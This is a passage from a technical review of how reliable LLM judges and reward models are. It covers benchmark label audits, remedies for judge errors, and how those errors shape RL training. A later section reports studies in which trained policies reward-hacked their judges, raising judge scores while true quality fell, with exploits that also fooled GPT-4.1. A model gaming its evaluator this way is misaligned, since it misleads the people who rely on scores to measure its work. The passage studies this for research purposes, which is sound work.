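An earlier check of RewardBench's labels was much more favourable. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 chat models. They then sampled 50 RewardBench pairs from those that their ten best reward models most often got wrong. Three senior PhD students working on language processing judged each pair, and their majority verdict matched the official label on 49 of the 50 (98%).

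This need not contradict the audit. Pairs that good models miss should be the most likely to have faulty labels, but these reward models were small, with at most about 10 billion parameters, and the ten best scored only 64% to 75% on Chat Hard. They missed many pairs because they were poor judges. The audit looked for pairs whose labels strong models reject and weaker models are more likely to accept, and a sample of small models' mistakes would contain few of those.

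The 50 pairs also came from all of RewardBench, including its safety and reasoning sections. Across all four sections, the audit flagged 86 of 2,652 pairs, or 3%, so a random sample of 50 would contain one or two. One error in 50 is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 11% among the pairs from which Ahrabian and colleagues drew their sample. Both results can therefore be right. The human check is good evidence that most of RewardBench's labels are sound, but it provides little evidence about Chat Hard.

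### A language model as referee

Land and Bikel could not have people review all 21,000 items, so the reference labels behind the 95%, 81% and 3% figures come from GPT-5.4. For each item, GPT-5.4 received arguments from up to three models for the official answer and from up to three for the main alternative, then classified the official answer as right, wrong or a matter of taste. Land and Bikel reviewed the top items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes marked the official answer right when both answers were defensible.

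The flags don't depend on these reference labels. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 judges, but removing it left the ranking of suspect items almost unchanged. A bias shared by most strong models would be harder to detect, because it would affect both the flags and the reference labels. The judging prompt should have reduced the risk of one such bias, a preference for padding, because it included the rule that an answer should contain no more and no less than the instruction requires.

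The audit also produced some probable false alarms. It flagged 6 of 165 questions (4%) from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and checked. Land and Bikel think that weaker models guessed on these questions while stronger ones gave the same plausible wrong answer, which is the same pattern a faulty label produces.

The number of label errors found can also depend on which model checks the labels. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chat answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 label errors in the test data, at least two of three models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed only 38. The models differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a label wrong. They probably disagree more on HH-RLHF than they would on Chat Hard, because preferences in open conversation depend more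 on taste than most Chat Hard pairs do. Still, the 41 flagged pairs are best treated as a list to check by hand.

### The reward model that agreed with suspect labels

Most reward models in the audit agreed with only 38% of the suspect labels on preference tests, but Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78%. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have included some of the test pairs, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to public tests.

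*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training data came from more than 40 public sources, so test pairs could plausibly have leaked into it. But a Qwen3-8B model of about the same size, trained on the same data, scored only 70.1% on RM-Bench's hard pairs, while the Llama version scored 86.5%. Leakage alone would not obviously produce such a difference, although one model may memorise more than another.

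Another possibility is that the Llama version learned the same priorities as the test designers. A model that always ranks factual correctness above completeness would agree with many flagged RM-Bench labels without having seen them. Land and Bikel couldn't settle the question because the training data are not public.

An experimental version of the model, trained on additional data, scored 93.5% on the hard pairs. If all the flagged labels in RM-Bench were wrong, a perfect judge would average only about 88% across the four subject areas. So either many of the flagged labels are right, or this model scores highly partly by matching wrong ones. The same doubt applies to the earlier evidence that a small Skywork-Reward-V2 model can reject longer wrong answers, because that evidence also came from public tests.

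## Which remedies help, and by how much

Newer models have closed most of the gap between Chat and Chat Hard without any special remedy. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's open model GPT-oss 120B scored 96.1% on Chat and 88.8% on Chat Hard with an ordinary comparison prompt. That is a gap of about seven points, compared with 39 for Llama 3 70B in 2024. About a tenth of the Chat Hard labels are suspect, so 88.8% is close to what a perfect judge would score. Researchers can still use Chat Hard to test whether a remedy helps a weak judge, but they need harder tests for strong ones.

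### Giving the judge a reference answer

A reference answer can help a judge that overlooks errors, because the judge only has to check where an answer differs from the reference. The simplest way to get a reference is to have the judge answer the question itself. References help less when a question has many good answers, since a good answer may be very different from the reference.

Zhang and colleagues' RevisEval builds a reference answer from the two answers being compared. A model improves one of them, chosen at random, using the other as a guide that may contain mistakes. The judge then compares both original answers with the improved version. In one case, an answer converted 15 °C to 77 °F, and the revision corrected this to 59 °F.

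In another case, the user asks for the correct word group for "Happy, Joyful". Answer A is "Happy -> Emotions" and answer B is "Emotions". GPT-4 preferred A, both without a reference answer and with one it had written itself, which called the two words synonyms. It chose B when given a revised reference, "Emotions". That reference is identical to B, so the revision had practically decided the comparison in advance, and a bad revision could just as easily lead the judge to the wrong answer.

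| Judge | Section | Plain prompt | With revised reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chat Hard | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | Chat Hard | 60.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | Chat | 96.4 | 93.3 |

(The paper labels the smaller model's RevisEval scores "gpt-4o", but their place in the table points to GPT-4o mini. It also prints identical scores for GPT-4 Turbo with and without RevisEval, which is probably a copying error.)

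GPT-4o got about 20 more Chat Hard pairs right and three more Chat pairs wrong. GPT-4o mini's accuracy gap between Chat and Chat Hard shrank from 36 points to 28, but more than a third of that reduction came from doing worse on Chat.

On the pairs of Zeng and colleagues, using a revised answer as the reference was no better than using GPT-4's own answer. GPT-4's accuracy was 72.6% without a reference, 79.9% with its own answer and 79.0% with a revised one. These pairs mostly have one right answer, so a reference written from scratch works well. On the more open-ended AlpacaFarm pairs, GPT-4's own answer lowered its accuracy from 70.9% to 67.7%, while a revised one raised it to 72.9%.

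RevisEval calls a model twice instead of once. The extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, because taking the majority of three plain verdicts raised GPT-4's score only from 72.6% to 74.9%. But the revising model has to be able to correct the error. With RevisEval, GPT-4o's overall score on JudgeBench rose from 50.3% to 64.0%, though it got one more programming pair wrong than without it.

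### Writing criteria for the task

A model can also write criteria for each request, to replace the broad qualities in the generic prompt. Sun and colleagues think models do this badly because their criteria describe good answers in general. Both answers may be clear and complete, so criteria like these don't separate them.

In their method, SVR, the researchers start with pairs that have known labels and ask a model what distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one, which produces a bank of about 1,000 criteria. A small network learns which criteria suit which prompts, and each criterion gets a weight. The researchers then look for pairs that the current criteria get wrong or only barely right, have a model write more answers that are plausible but worse, and extract new criteria from those. They stop changing the bank after three rounds.

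For a new pair, the judge compares the answers on six criteria, and a script adds up the results:

F = Σ αᵢ · wᵢ · zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the result on criterion i (from −1.25 to 1.25), αᵢ is how relevant that criterion is to the prompt, and wᵢ is how important it is in general. The first answer wins if F is positive.

Sun and colleagues tested SVR on RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs of answers with subtle differences and misleading surface features. GPT-oss 120B scored 55.2% with a plain prompt, 59.0% with criteria it wrote itself and 82.8% with SVR. It scored 83.1% with criteria that people had written for each request. With SVR's six criteria weighted equally, accuracy fell to 64.3%. Most of the gain therefore depended on the weights, which the plain prompt doesn't specify.

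On Chat Hard, SVR scored 87.3%, slightly below the plain prompt's 88.8%, while self-written criteria scored only 72.9%. On RewardBench 2, SVR raised accuracy on the precise-instruction questions from 67.5% to 81.9% but lowered it on the safety questions from 83.3% to 72.4%.

One of SVR's mistakes shows why good criteria may not help with trick pairs. A user asked the assistant to polish a self-introduction for graduate school. One answer returned the polished text, and the other gave four bullet points on how to improve it. SVR preferred the bullet points because its criteria rewarded clear structure and coherence, and none of them covered whether the answer had done the task.

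### Starting from the differences

SVR selects its criteria before the judge sees the answers. In OpenRS, the system from *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the judge instead lists the important differences between the two answers, then writes weighted criteria about those differences. The judge scores the pair on each criterion from −2 to 2, and a script takes the weighted average.

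Suppose answer A follows the instruction much better than answer B (+2, weight 3) but is a little less polished (−1, weight 1). The weighted average is (3 × 2 − 1 × 1) / 4 = 1.25, so A wins clearly. With equal weights, it would be only 0.5.

The judge follows a general guide on how to write the criteria, which ones take priority and which faults an answer must not have. Jia and colleagues improved this guide without training the judge. They tried many small edits and kept those that raised the judge's agreement with human labels on about 2,000 pairs.

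| Version of OpenRS, with Qwen3-235B as judge | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 90.7 |
| Judge sees both answers but doesn't list differences first | 88.9 |
| Criteria written from the prompt alone | 86.2 |
| Original guide, before the edits | 85.4 |

Writing the criteria after seeing the answers thus added up to 4.5 points. However, a judge that already favours an answer may write criteria to suit it. In the SAGE experiments, judges were more consistent when they kept one rubric for all answers to a question, so OpenRS may make its criteria more relevant but its judgments somewhat less consistent.

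A small judge can't always apply the criteria it writes. OpenRS with Qwen3-8B scored 75.1% overall on RewardBench 2, but only 26.9% on its precise-instruction questions.

### The order of the options matters too

Rubrics introduce a bias towards scores listed in certain positions. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six open-weight judges grade single answers with a rubric that describes each score from 1 to 5. They listed the five descriptions in ten orders, so that every score appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. When grading news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-oss 20B favoured the first position instead.

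On datasets with four answers per prompt, the researchers compared each answer's average grade over ten answer orders with its average over ten runs in one fixed order. The highest-graded answer differed between the two methods for 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Ties may explain part of this. A judge that repeats its whole-number grades when the order is fixed will often leave two answers tied for the top grade, and averaging over several orders separates them.

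Telling the judges to ignore the order of the options made almost no difference. Averaging over three orders gave about 70% of the improvement in agreement with human grades that ten orders gave, while averaging ten runs in the same order gave only 8%. These figures don't measure the reliability of SVR and OpenRS, which compare two answers on each criterion instead of grading one answer at a time, but they do mean that anyone who uses a graded rubric to pick a winner should average the grades over a few different orders of the options.

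### One more sentence, or eight more grades

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) tested cheaper changes on RewardBench 2. Their judges graded each of the four answers separately from 1 to 10, with built-in reasoning turned off. In one change, they added a sentence to the generic prompt. For Focus, the successor to Chat Hard, the sentence was an instruction to consider whether the answer addresses the query, stays on topic and has substance. In another, they averaged eight grades for each answer.

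| Method, with GPT-5.4 as judge | All questions | Focus | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic prompt | 71.7 | 70.1 | 1.0 |
| Extra sentence | 74.7 | 72.3 | 1.1 |
| Eight grades | 81.5 | 81.8 | 5.0 |
| Both | 83.6 | 82.8 | 5.3 |

The extra sentence adds almost nothing to the cost of running the judge, but its benefit in the Focus category is within the margin of error. It helped most on mathematics, where accuracy rose from 61.2% to 73.2%. RewardBench 2 labels each question with its category, but a judge in everyday use would have to identify the category before choosing the sentence.

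Much of the gain from eight grades probably comes from breaking ties. A tie for first place counted as an error, and GPT-5.4 produced one on 20.4% of questions with single grades and 4.5% with eight. When there was a clear winner, it was the right answer 90% of the time with single grades and 85% with eight. If every tie had been between the right answer and one wrong answer, picking between them at random would have raised the single-grade score to about 82%, as high as the score with eight grades.

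A pairwise judge that must pick a winner has no ties to break, so repeating the judgment should help it less. That fits the small improvement Zhang and colleagues got from three plain verdicts.

Repeating the comparison and taking the majority verdict also can't correct a mistake that the judge makes most of the time. If a judge is right on a pair with probability 0.6 and its verdicts are independent, the majority of three verdicts is right 65% of the time and the majority of nine is right 73% of the time. If the probability is 0.4, as it might be on an adversarial pair, the majority is right 35% of the time with three verdicts and 27% with nine.

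Repeated grading can still be good value with a cheap model. With eight grades and the extra sentence, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 85.8% for 1.3 times the cost of grading once with GPT-5.4. In the GPT-5.4 family, three grades gave about 70% of the gain from eight.

### Longer prompts make stricter judges

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested whether longer instructions help, using ten reasoning models as judges. The judges saw 600 difficult questions with the correct answers and decided whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered each one correctly. The prompts ranged from a short statement of the task to a version that added principles, a step-by-step procedure and many examples.

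Average accuracy fell only slightly, from 96.6% with the shortest prompt to 96.0% with the longest. But DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped from 98.1% to 93.7% and GPT-5.6 Terra from 97.4% to 93.5%, while Gemini 3.7 Flash improved by a percentage point.

The longest prompt mainly changed which errors the judges made. Out of 12,000 verdicts per prompt, wrongly accepted answers fell from about 330 to 249, while wrongly rejected ones rose from about 76 to 226. A long list of rules gives a judge more grounds to reject answers, including correct ones.

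In a pairwise comparison, extra strictness applies to both answers and may partly cancel out. It could still lead to the wrong choice if the better answer breaks a minor rule and the worse one has a serious fault that no rule mentions. The experiment supports using short prompts to check answers against a key, but it is only indirect evidence about chat comparisons.

### Training the judge on reasons

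Developers can also change the judge itself, usually through reinforcement learning on its verdicts. The judge writes several assessments of the same pair, each ending in a verdict. An assessment scores 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the successful assessments more likely and the others less likely.

The problem is that training gives every word in an assessment the same credit. One assessment might correctly decide that the length limit matters most, but miscount the words and pick the wrong answer. Another might ignore the limit, praise the better answer's tone and happen to be right. Training discourages the first and reinforces the second, including its choice of criterion. Over many pairs, the better criterion should lead to the right choice more often, but learning it this way is slow and noisy.

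Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, make use of the one or two sentences in which human annotators explained their preferences. One model plays two roles. The student sees the prompt and the two answers, and the teacher also sees the human reason. The student writes an assessment, and at each word the method compares the probabilities that student and teacher give to every possible next word. (Strictly, it works on tokens.) Training moves the student towards the teacher by reducing

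L = (1/T) · Σₜ KL(student at t ‖ teacher at t)

where T is the number of words in the assessment and KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Unlike a single point for the verdict, this gives the student separate guidance at the place where it names a criterion.

In one assessment, the user had asked for a project description of one or two sentences, and the human reason mentioned this. The student was about to name completeness as a criterion, while the teacher, which had the reason, gave more weight to precision, focus and adherence. In a sample of such assessments, words that name or define criteria made up 16.7% of the text but accounted for 44.4% of the total difference between student and teacher.

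The full method skips the 70% of positions where the reason reduced the teacher's uncertainty most. Hong and colleagues believe that training on those positions teaches the student to memorise particular wordings. The table compares judges built from the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Test | Verdict only | Reasons, all positions | Reasons, selected positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Chat | 74.1 | 76.7 | 80.5 |
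| RewardBench 2, Focus | 80.0 | 86.3 | 85.7 |
| RewardBench 2, Precise instructions | 42.5 | 40.6 | 48.8 |
| RewardBench 2, Mathematics | 87.4 | 81.4 | 84.2 |

The Focus result is the most relevant to trick pairs. The reasons added about six points there, and selecting positions added nothing. The gain on RM-Bench Chat is harder to interpret because many labels on its hard pairs are suspect. On mathematics, verdict-only training did better, presumably because the criterion is obvious and the judge mostly needs practice applying it.

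Training takes more resources at the start than writing a new prompt, and it needs preference data with written reasons. A vague reason such as "B is better overall" would teach the judge little about which criterion to choose. Once trained, the judge doesn't need written reasons, so each comparison takes no more compute than before.

### Why nine judges are not nine votes

A panel of different models can outvote a mistake that only one of them makes. How much this helps depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If k judges are equally reliable and their errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel carries about as much information as this number of independent judges:

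effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges count as nine votes if the correlation between them, φ, is 0, and as one vote if it is 1. With a φ of 0.391, they count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or about 2.2 effective votes. Three judges with the same correlation already give 1.7, and adding more judges could never raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff's answer-checking data allow a rough estimate of φ. They tried 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort on 600 answers. The combinations made 1,267 errors in total, 1,004 of them on the same 47 answers. This overlap implies an average correlation of at least 0.25, so nine such judges would provide at most three effective votes. The true number of effective votes may be lower, because the researchers treated a verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the combinations agreed on it, which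 would hide any error that nearly all of them shared.

Small panels of judges are still worthwhile. In a separate task, the same ten models rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the deviation from human ratings by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity, and more judges added little. Using three prompts with one model helped less than using three models.

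A majority vote helps least on adversarial pairs, because the same surface quality misleads many judges. LLaMA-2-70B and ChatGPT were both weak on these pairs, so adding LLaMA-2-70B to a panel with ChatGPT would mostly have added a second vote for the wrong answer.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Referral saves money by using a cheap judge for most pairs and sending only the doubtful ones to an expensive judge or a person. If 20% of the pairs go to the expensive judge, the total cost is that of running the cheap judge on every pair plus a fifth of what the expensive one would cost on every pair. This is worthwhile only if the referred pairs include most of the cheap judge's errors.

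JEV, the inexpensive judge that Li and colleagues tested, suits this arrangement because it gives a probability with each verdict. A script could accept a verdict at 95% and refer the pair for a second opinion at 55%. Few ordinary preference pairs would need referral, since JEV nearly matched GPT-6 Astra on them. JEV fell well behind on pairs with an elaborate wrong answer, and referral would help there only if its probabilities were lower when it was wrong.

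Lail and Markham tried a version without stated probabilities. They had GPT-5.4 mini grade each answer eight times and treated a wide spread of grades as a sign of doubt. The spread only weakly predicted errors. In a pair of one wrong and one right judgment, the wrong one had the wider spread about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

Referring answers to the full GPT-5.4 showed no advantage over averaging grades from GPT-5.4 mini. Using the spread of grades to decide how many to request from the full model gave 74.9% accuracy at 1.6 times the baseline cost, while averaging eight grades from mini gave 79.2% at 1.2 times the baseline cost. The 74.9% figure comes from only about 340 questions, so it could be off by nearly five points. Part of the problem was that the researchers referred single answers rather than whole questions, and replacing the grade of one answer in four often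 leaves the same answer on top.

A verdict that flips when the answers swap positions is another possible sign of doubt. Checking for this takes only one more run, but it misses errors that the judge repeats in both orders.

### Matching the remedy to the pair

| Remedy | Pairs it can help with | Pairs it can't help with |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | The judge misses an error but can answer the question correctly itself | The judge can't solve the problem, or good answers vary widely (revising an answer helps with the latter) |
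| Weighted criteria | The judge sees that an answer ignores the instruction but gives this too little weight | The judge doesn't see the fault, or no criterion covers it |
| Repeated grading | The verdict wavers, or whole-number grades tie | The judge makes the same mistake every time |
| Training on reasons | The judge tends to choose the wrong criterion | The judge chooses the right criterion but applies it badly |
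| Panel of different models | One model has an unusual bias | The wrong answer appeals to most models |
| Referral | The cheap judge is unsure and the stronger one knows better | The cheap judge is confidently wrong |

To find out why a judge fails, a developer can take a few dozen of its errors and ask the judge whether each answer does what the user asked. If it replies correctly, it can detect the fault, and changing the weights should help. If it doesn't, the developer needs to give it a reference answer or use a stronger model.

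When people disagree about a pair because of taste, there is no right answer for these remedies to find, though fitting the weights to a particular audience, as Cao and colleagues did, can bring a judge closer to that audience's preferences. When two answers are equally good, a remedy can make the judge worse. A judge that gives both answers an 8 correctly calls a tie, but averaging eight grades may put one ahead by a fraction of a point.

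## What the errors do when the judge supplies the reward

The case against using a weak judge as a reward is that training will move the policy towards answers that look good but miss the request. This argument depends on three premises. First, when the judge errs on trick pairs, it tends to prefer the more polished answer, because it misses that answer's fault or gives it too little weight. Second, training makes answers that the judge rates highly more common. Third, a policy can usually improve its polish more easily than its adherence to instructions.

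### From a score to a change in the policy

A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, often eight, and the judge scores them. A script then works out how far each score is above or below the group's average:

Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Rⱼ is the score of answer j. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If four answers score 8, 6, 5 and 5, the average is 6, so the first becomes more likely and the last two less likely. Adding two points to all four scores would change nothing, because only score differences between answers to the same prompt matter.

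Random scoring errors partly cancel out over many prompts, but errors that favour the same feature add up. If the judge scores a polished answer to the wrong question above the group's average, the policy will learn to write more answers like it, and the judge will probably overrate those too.

A policy may improve its polish first even if the judge gives adherence more weight. Suppose the score is polish plus three times adherence, and a given amount of training can add either one unit of adherence or four units of polish. The adherence gain would then raise the score by three points and the polish gain by four.

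An easy quality can crowd out a hard one in training, but it doesn't always. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on requests with two constraints that a program could check, and gave half a point for each constraint met. When one constraint was much easier for the model from the start, it sometimes learned only that one. With a reward only for meeting both, it could learn both. But for some other pairs of constraints, the half points worked well and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

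### Objections to the premises

A judge's rare errors can become common when it supplies the reward, because training keeps producing new answers and reinforces whichever ones score well. Once the policy produces an answer that the judge overrates, training can make similar answers more frequent. Current judges make few of these errors, and GPT-oss 120B, for example, scores close to the practical limit on Chat Hard. But a benchmark only measures how often a judge errs on a fixed set of answers.

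The third premise may fail if a policy's answers are already so polished that more polish would barely raise its reward. Developers can also penalise length, but a judge may still overrate other features, such as formatting or a confident tone.

The second premise is too simple, because a high rating doesn't always make an answer common. Shang and colleagues analyse a simplified policy with a single prompt, in which each answer has a logit, a number that determines its probability. If no two answers share any features, the logit of answer y changes at the rate

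π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the policy's average reward. A mistaken reward has little effect if the policy almost never writes the answer, or if the reward is still below average.

Some errors even help the policy learn. In one simulation, the best answer earned a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The mediocre answer was more probable at the start, so the policy stalled on it for a long time. When the researchers gave the mediocre answer an incorrect reward of −1, the policy went straight to the best one.

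### Does a policy write trick pairs?

The most serious objection is that answers sampled from one policy may rarely resemble pairs built to deceive. In a typical Neighbor pair, a weak model answers the user's question and a stronger writer answers a different one. Eight answers from one policy to one prompt usually address the same question with about the same polish. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, make this criticism of tests with artificially produced wrong answers. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training against a model of human preferences.)

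The formula from Shang and colleagues supports the objection, since π(y) is tiny for answers that the policy almost never writes. They also prove a stronger result. Suppose the judge's reward is wrong only for a certain set of answers. Training on it then gives nearly the same policy as training on the true reward, provided that the initial probability of that set is at most

2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T))

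Here ε is the largest difference allowed between the two policies, Δ is the size of the largest reward error, B is a constant of the model and T is the training time. If ε = 0.05 and the other three equal 1, the set's initial probability can be at most about 1 in 220,000. Doubling the training time lowers the limit to about 1 in 5 billion, so the guarantee weakens very quickly as training continues. Breaking the condition doesn't mean that training will go wrong, because the condition is stricter than necessary.

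So the objection is strongest for short training runs and for best-of-N, which leaves the policy unchanged. During a long training run, the policy may learn to write answers that it would almost never have written at the start.

### What a judge gains by choosing between two answers

Best-of-N with two answers is the simplest use of a judge as a reward. Suppose the better answer is always worth d more than the worse one. Compared with always taking the worse answer, random choice gains d/2 on average, a perfect judge gains d, and a judge with accuracy a gains a·d. The judge's share of the possible improvement over random choice is therefore

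(a·d − d/2) / (d − d/2) = 2a − 1

A judge that is right 80% of the time captures 60% of the possible gain over picking answers at random, and one that is right 60% of the time captures only 20%. At 50% accuracy there is no gain, and below that the judge is worse than random picking. At 40% accuracy, the share is −20%. LLaMA-2-70B was right on 19% of Neighbor pairs in 2023, which gives −62%.

The formula assumes that every pair has the same gap in quality. If the gaps differ, mistakes on pairs with large gaps lose more quality. Suppose a judge is right on 80 pairs with a gap of 1 and wrong on 20 pairs with a gap of 4. Its gains and losses cancel out, so it captures none of the possible gain despite being 80% accurate. If the 80 pairs had a gap of 4 and the 20 pairs a gap of 1, it would capture 88%. A judge that misses only trivial differences is therefore a much better selector than its accuracy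 suggests, and one that prefers answers to the wrong question is a worse one.

### Choosing the best of four

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from two Llama models. GPT-5 graded each answer separately from 0 to 100. The grades had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, a level many developers would accept. But choosing the answer with the highest grade captured only 21.0% of the possible gain over random choice.

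The overall correlation is misleading because it mixes two skills, telling which prompts get good answers from every model and ranking the answers to a single prompt. A judge with only the first skill will still agree with the reference scores overall, because differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in those scores. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27. The within-prompt correlation is the one that matters in GRPO, which subtracts the mean reward for each prompt and so removes anything its answers share.

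Ties made things worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different grades and gave both answers the same grade in two thirds of pairs, which left the choice between them to chance.

Landesberg also tested five judges on a sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Share of gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
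| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Easy comparisons can hide this kind of weakness, as the easy Chat pairs did. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the main judge's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its captured share from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the good answers.

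The reference scores probably come from GPT-5 rather than human votes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same collection of answers, with reference scores from GPT-5. If it is the same collection, the study measures how well one set of model grades predicts another.

On 7,000 pairs of answers, grading each answer separately captured 21.1% of the possible gain, while comparing the two directly captured 61.2%, mostly because ties fell from 59.8% of pairs to 3.9%. About 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, but the improvement doesn't depend on them. If both methods got all of those right, leaving them out would lower the figures to roughly 15% and 58%.

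Both percentages almost exactly match 2a − 1, where a is the measured accuracy (60.5% and 80.6%) with ties counted as half right. But the pairwise judge was more accurate when the quality gap was large, which should have put its share above the formula's value. Landesberg may therefore have calculated these shares from accuracy rather than from the reference scores.

Comparing answers in pairs lost its advantage when there were four answers to choose from. Landesberg had judges compare all six pairs for each prompt. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1 mini captured 12.3% of the gain this way and 26.2% with separate grades. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 captured 68.6% with pairs and 79.8% with separate grades. That 79.8% is far above the 21.0% GPT-5 captured in the main test, so the two tests probably differed in more than their size, and neither 79.8% nor 21.0% is a reliable measure of GPT-5.

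The test closest to training used four answers from a single policy, Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4.1 mini captured 2.2% of the possible gain, despite an overall correlation of 0.70. This suggests that a policy's own answers, though they may contain few traps, can be too similar for the judge to tell which is best. But the test had only 24 prompts, and Landesberg did not train any models.

### Training against judges that reason

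Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies and compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that give only a score. To measure both against a fixed standard, they treated a larger model, GPT-oss 120B, as a "gold-standard" judge. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. They first trained the reasoning judges to imitate its written reasoning as well, then trained them further with a reward for accurate scores.

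The small judges then supplied the reward for training three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, both the small judge and the gold judge scored the policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts. If the small judge's scores rise while the gold judge's fall, the policy is reward hacking, which means raising its reward without improving its answers.

Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge was reward hacking by the end. Most got the top score of 9 from the small judge while their gold scores fell. Larger judges delayed the reward hacking but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving too far from the original policy didn't prevent it either. Gold scores kept rising for the policies trained against the standard reasoning judges.

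Agreement with the gold judge before training did not predict these results. The table lists this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, multiplied by 100.

| Small judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policy's gold scores by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Poor |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Poor |
| 8B, reasoning, without the imitation stage | 86.0 | Poor |
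| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | High |

The judge with the highest agreement led to a poor policy, and the one with the lowest agreement led to a good one by the gold judge's standard. Testing a judge on existing answers can't show how it will treat the new kinds of answers a policy develops when trained against it.

The reasoning judges' apparent success came partly from weaknesses they shared with the gold judge. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the policies had learned to exploit these weaknesses. Changing the gold judge's instructions to target the problem didn't fix it. The exploit also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, a trained Llama 3.1 8B scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard test, ahead of the far stronger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

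These results weaken the objection that policies don't write deceptive answers. With the reasoning judges, gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, which suggests that the policy had learned to do something it rarely or never did at the start. The results also show the limits of the 2a − 1 formula. In a smaller experiment with pairwise judges, a non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 90.0% of pairs, which by the formula is enough to capture 80% of the gain from a single choice between two answers, but training against it still led to severe reward hacking.

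The study confirms only part of the argument from Chat Hard. The policies exploited errors in their judges, as expected, but those errors involved more than a preference for polish. A judge could score perfectly on Chat Hard and still have such a weakness.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict the result of training?

In 2024 Frick and colleagues tested whether a reward model's benchmark scores predict how well it trains a policy. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B with each of nine reward models that scored high on RewardBench. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and its highest-scoring answer and a lower-ranked one became a training pair for DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models' answers.

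The best copy gained 38 rating points over the original model. Four of the nine copies ended slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary human preferences predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings.

With only nine models, the true value behind that 0.77 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The negative result is also less striking than it sounds, because all nine had high RewardBench scores, which left little variation to predict from. Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average. They attribute this to the policy's ability to exploit any weak area during training.

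Malik and colleagues asked the same question with RewardBench 2 and got different answers for selection and training. For selection, they had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from one policy, on tasks such as mathematics, programming and factual questions. The models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. The correlation was lower for Focus, the successor to Chat Hard. They point out that none of the tasks directly tests the skill that Focus measures, so the lower correlation doesn't show that the skill is unimportant.

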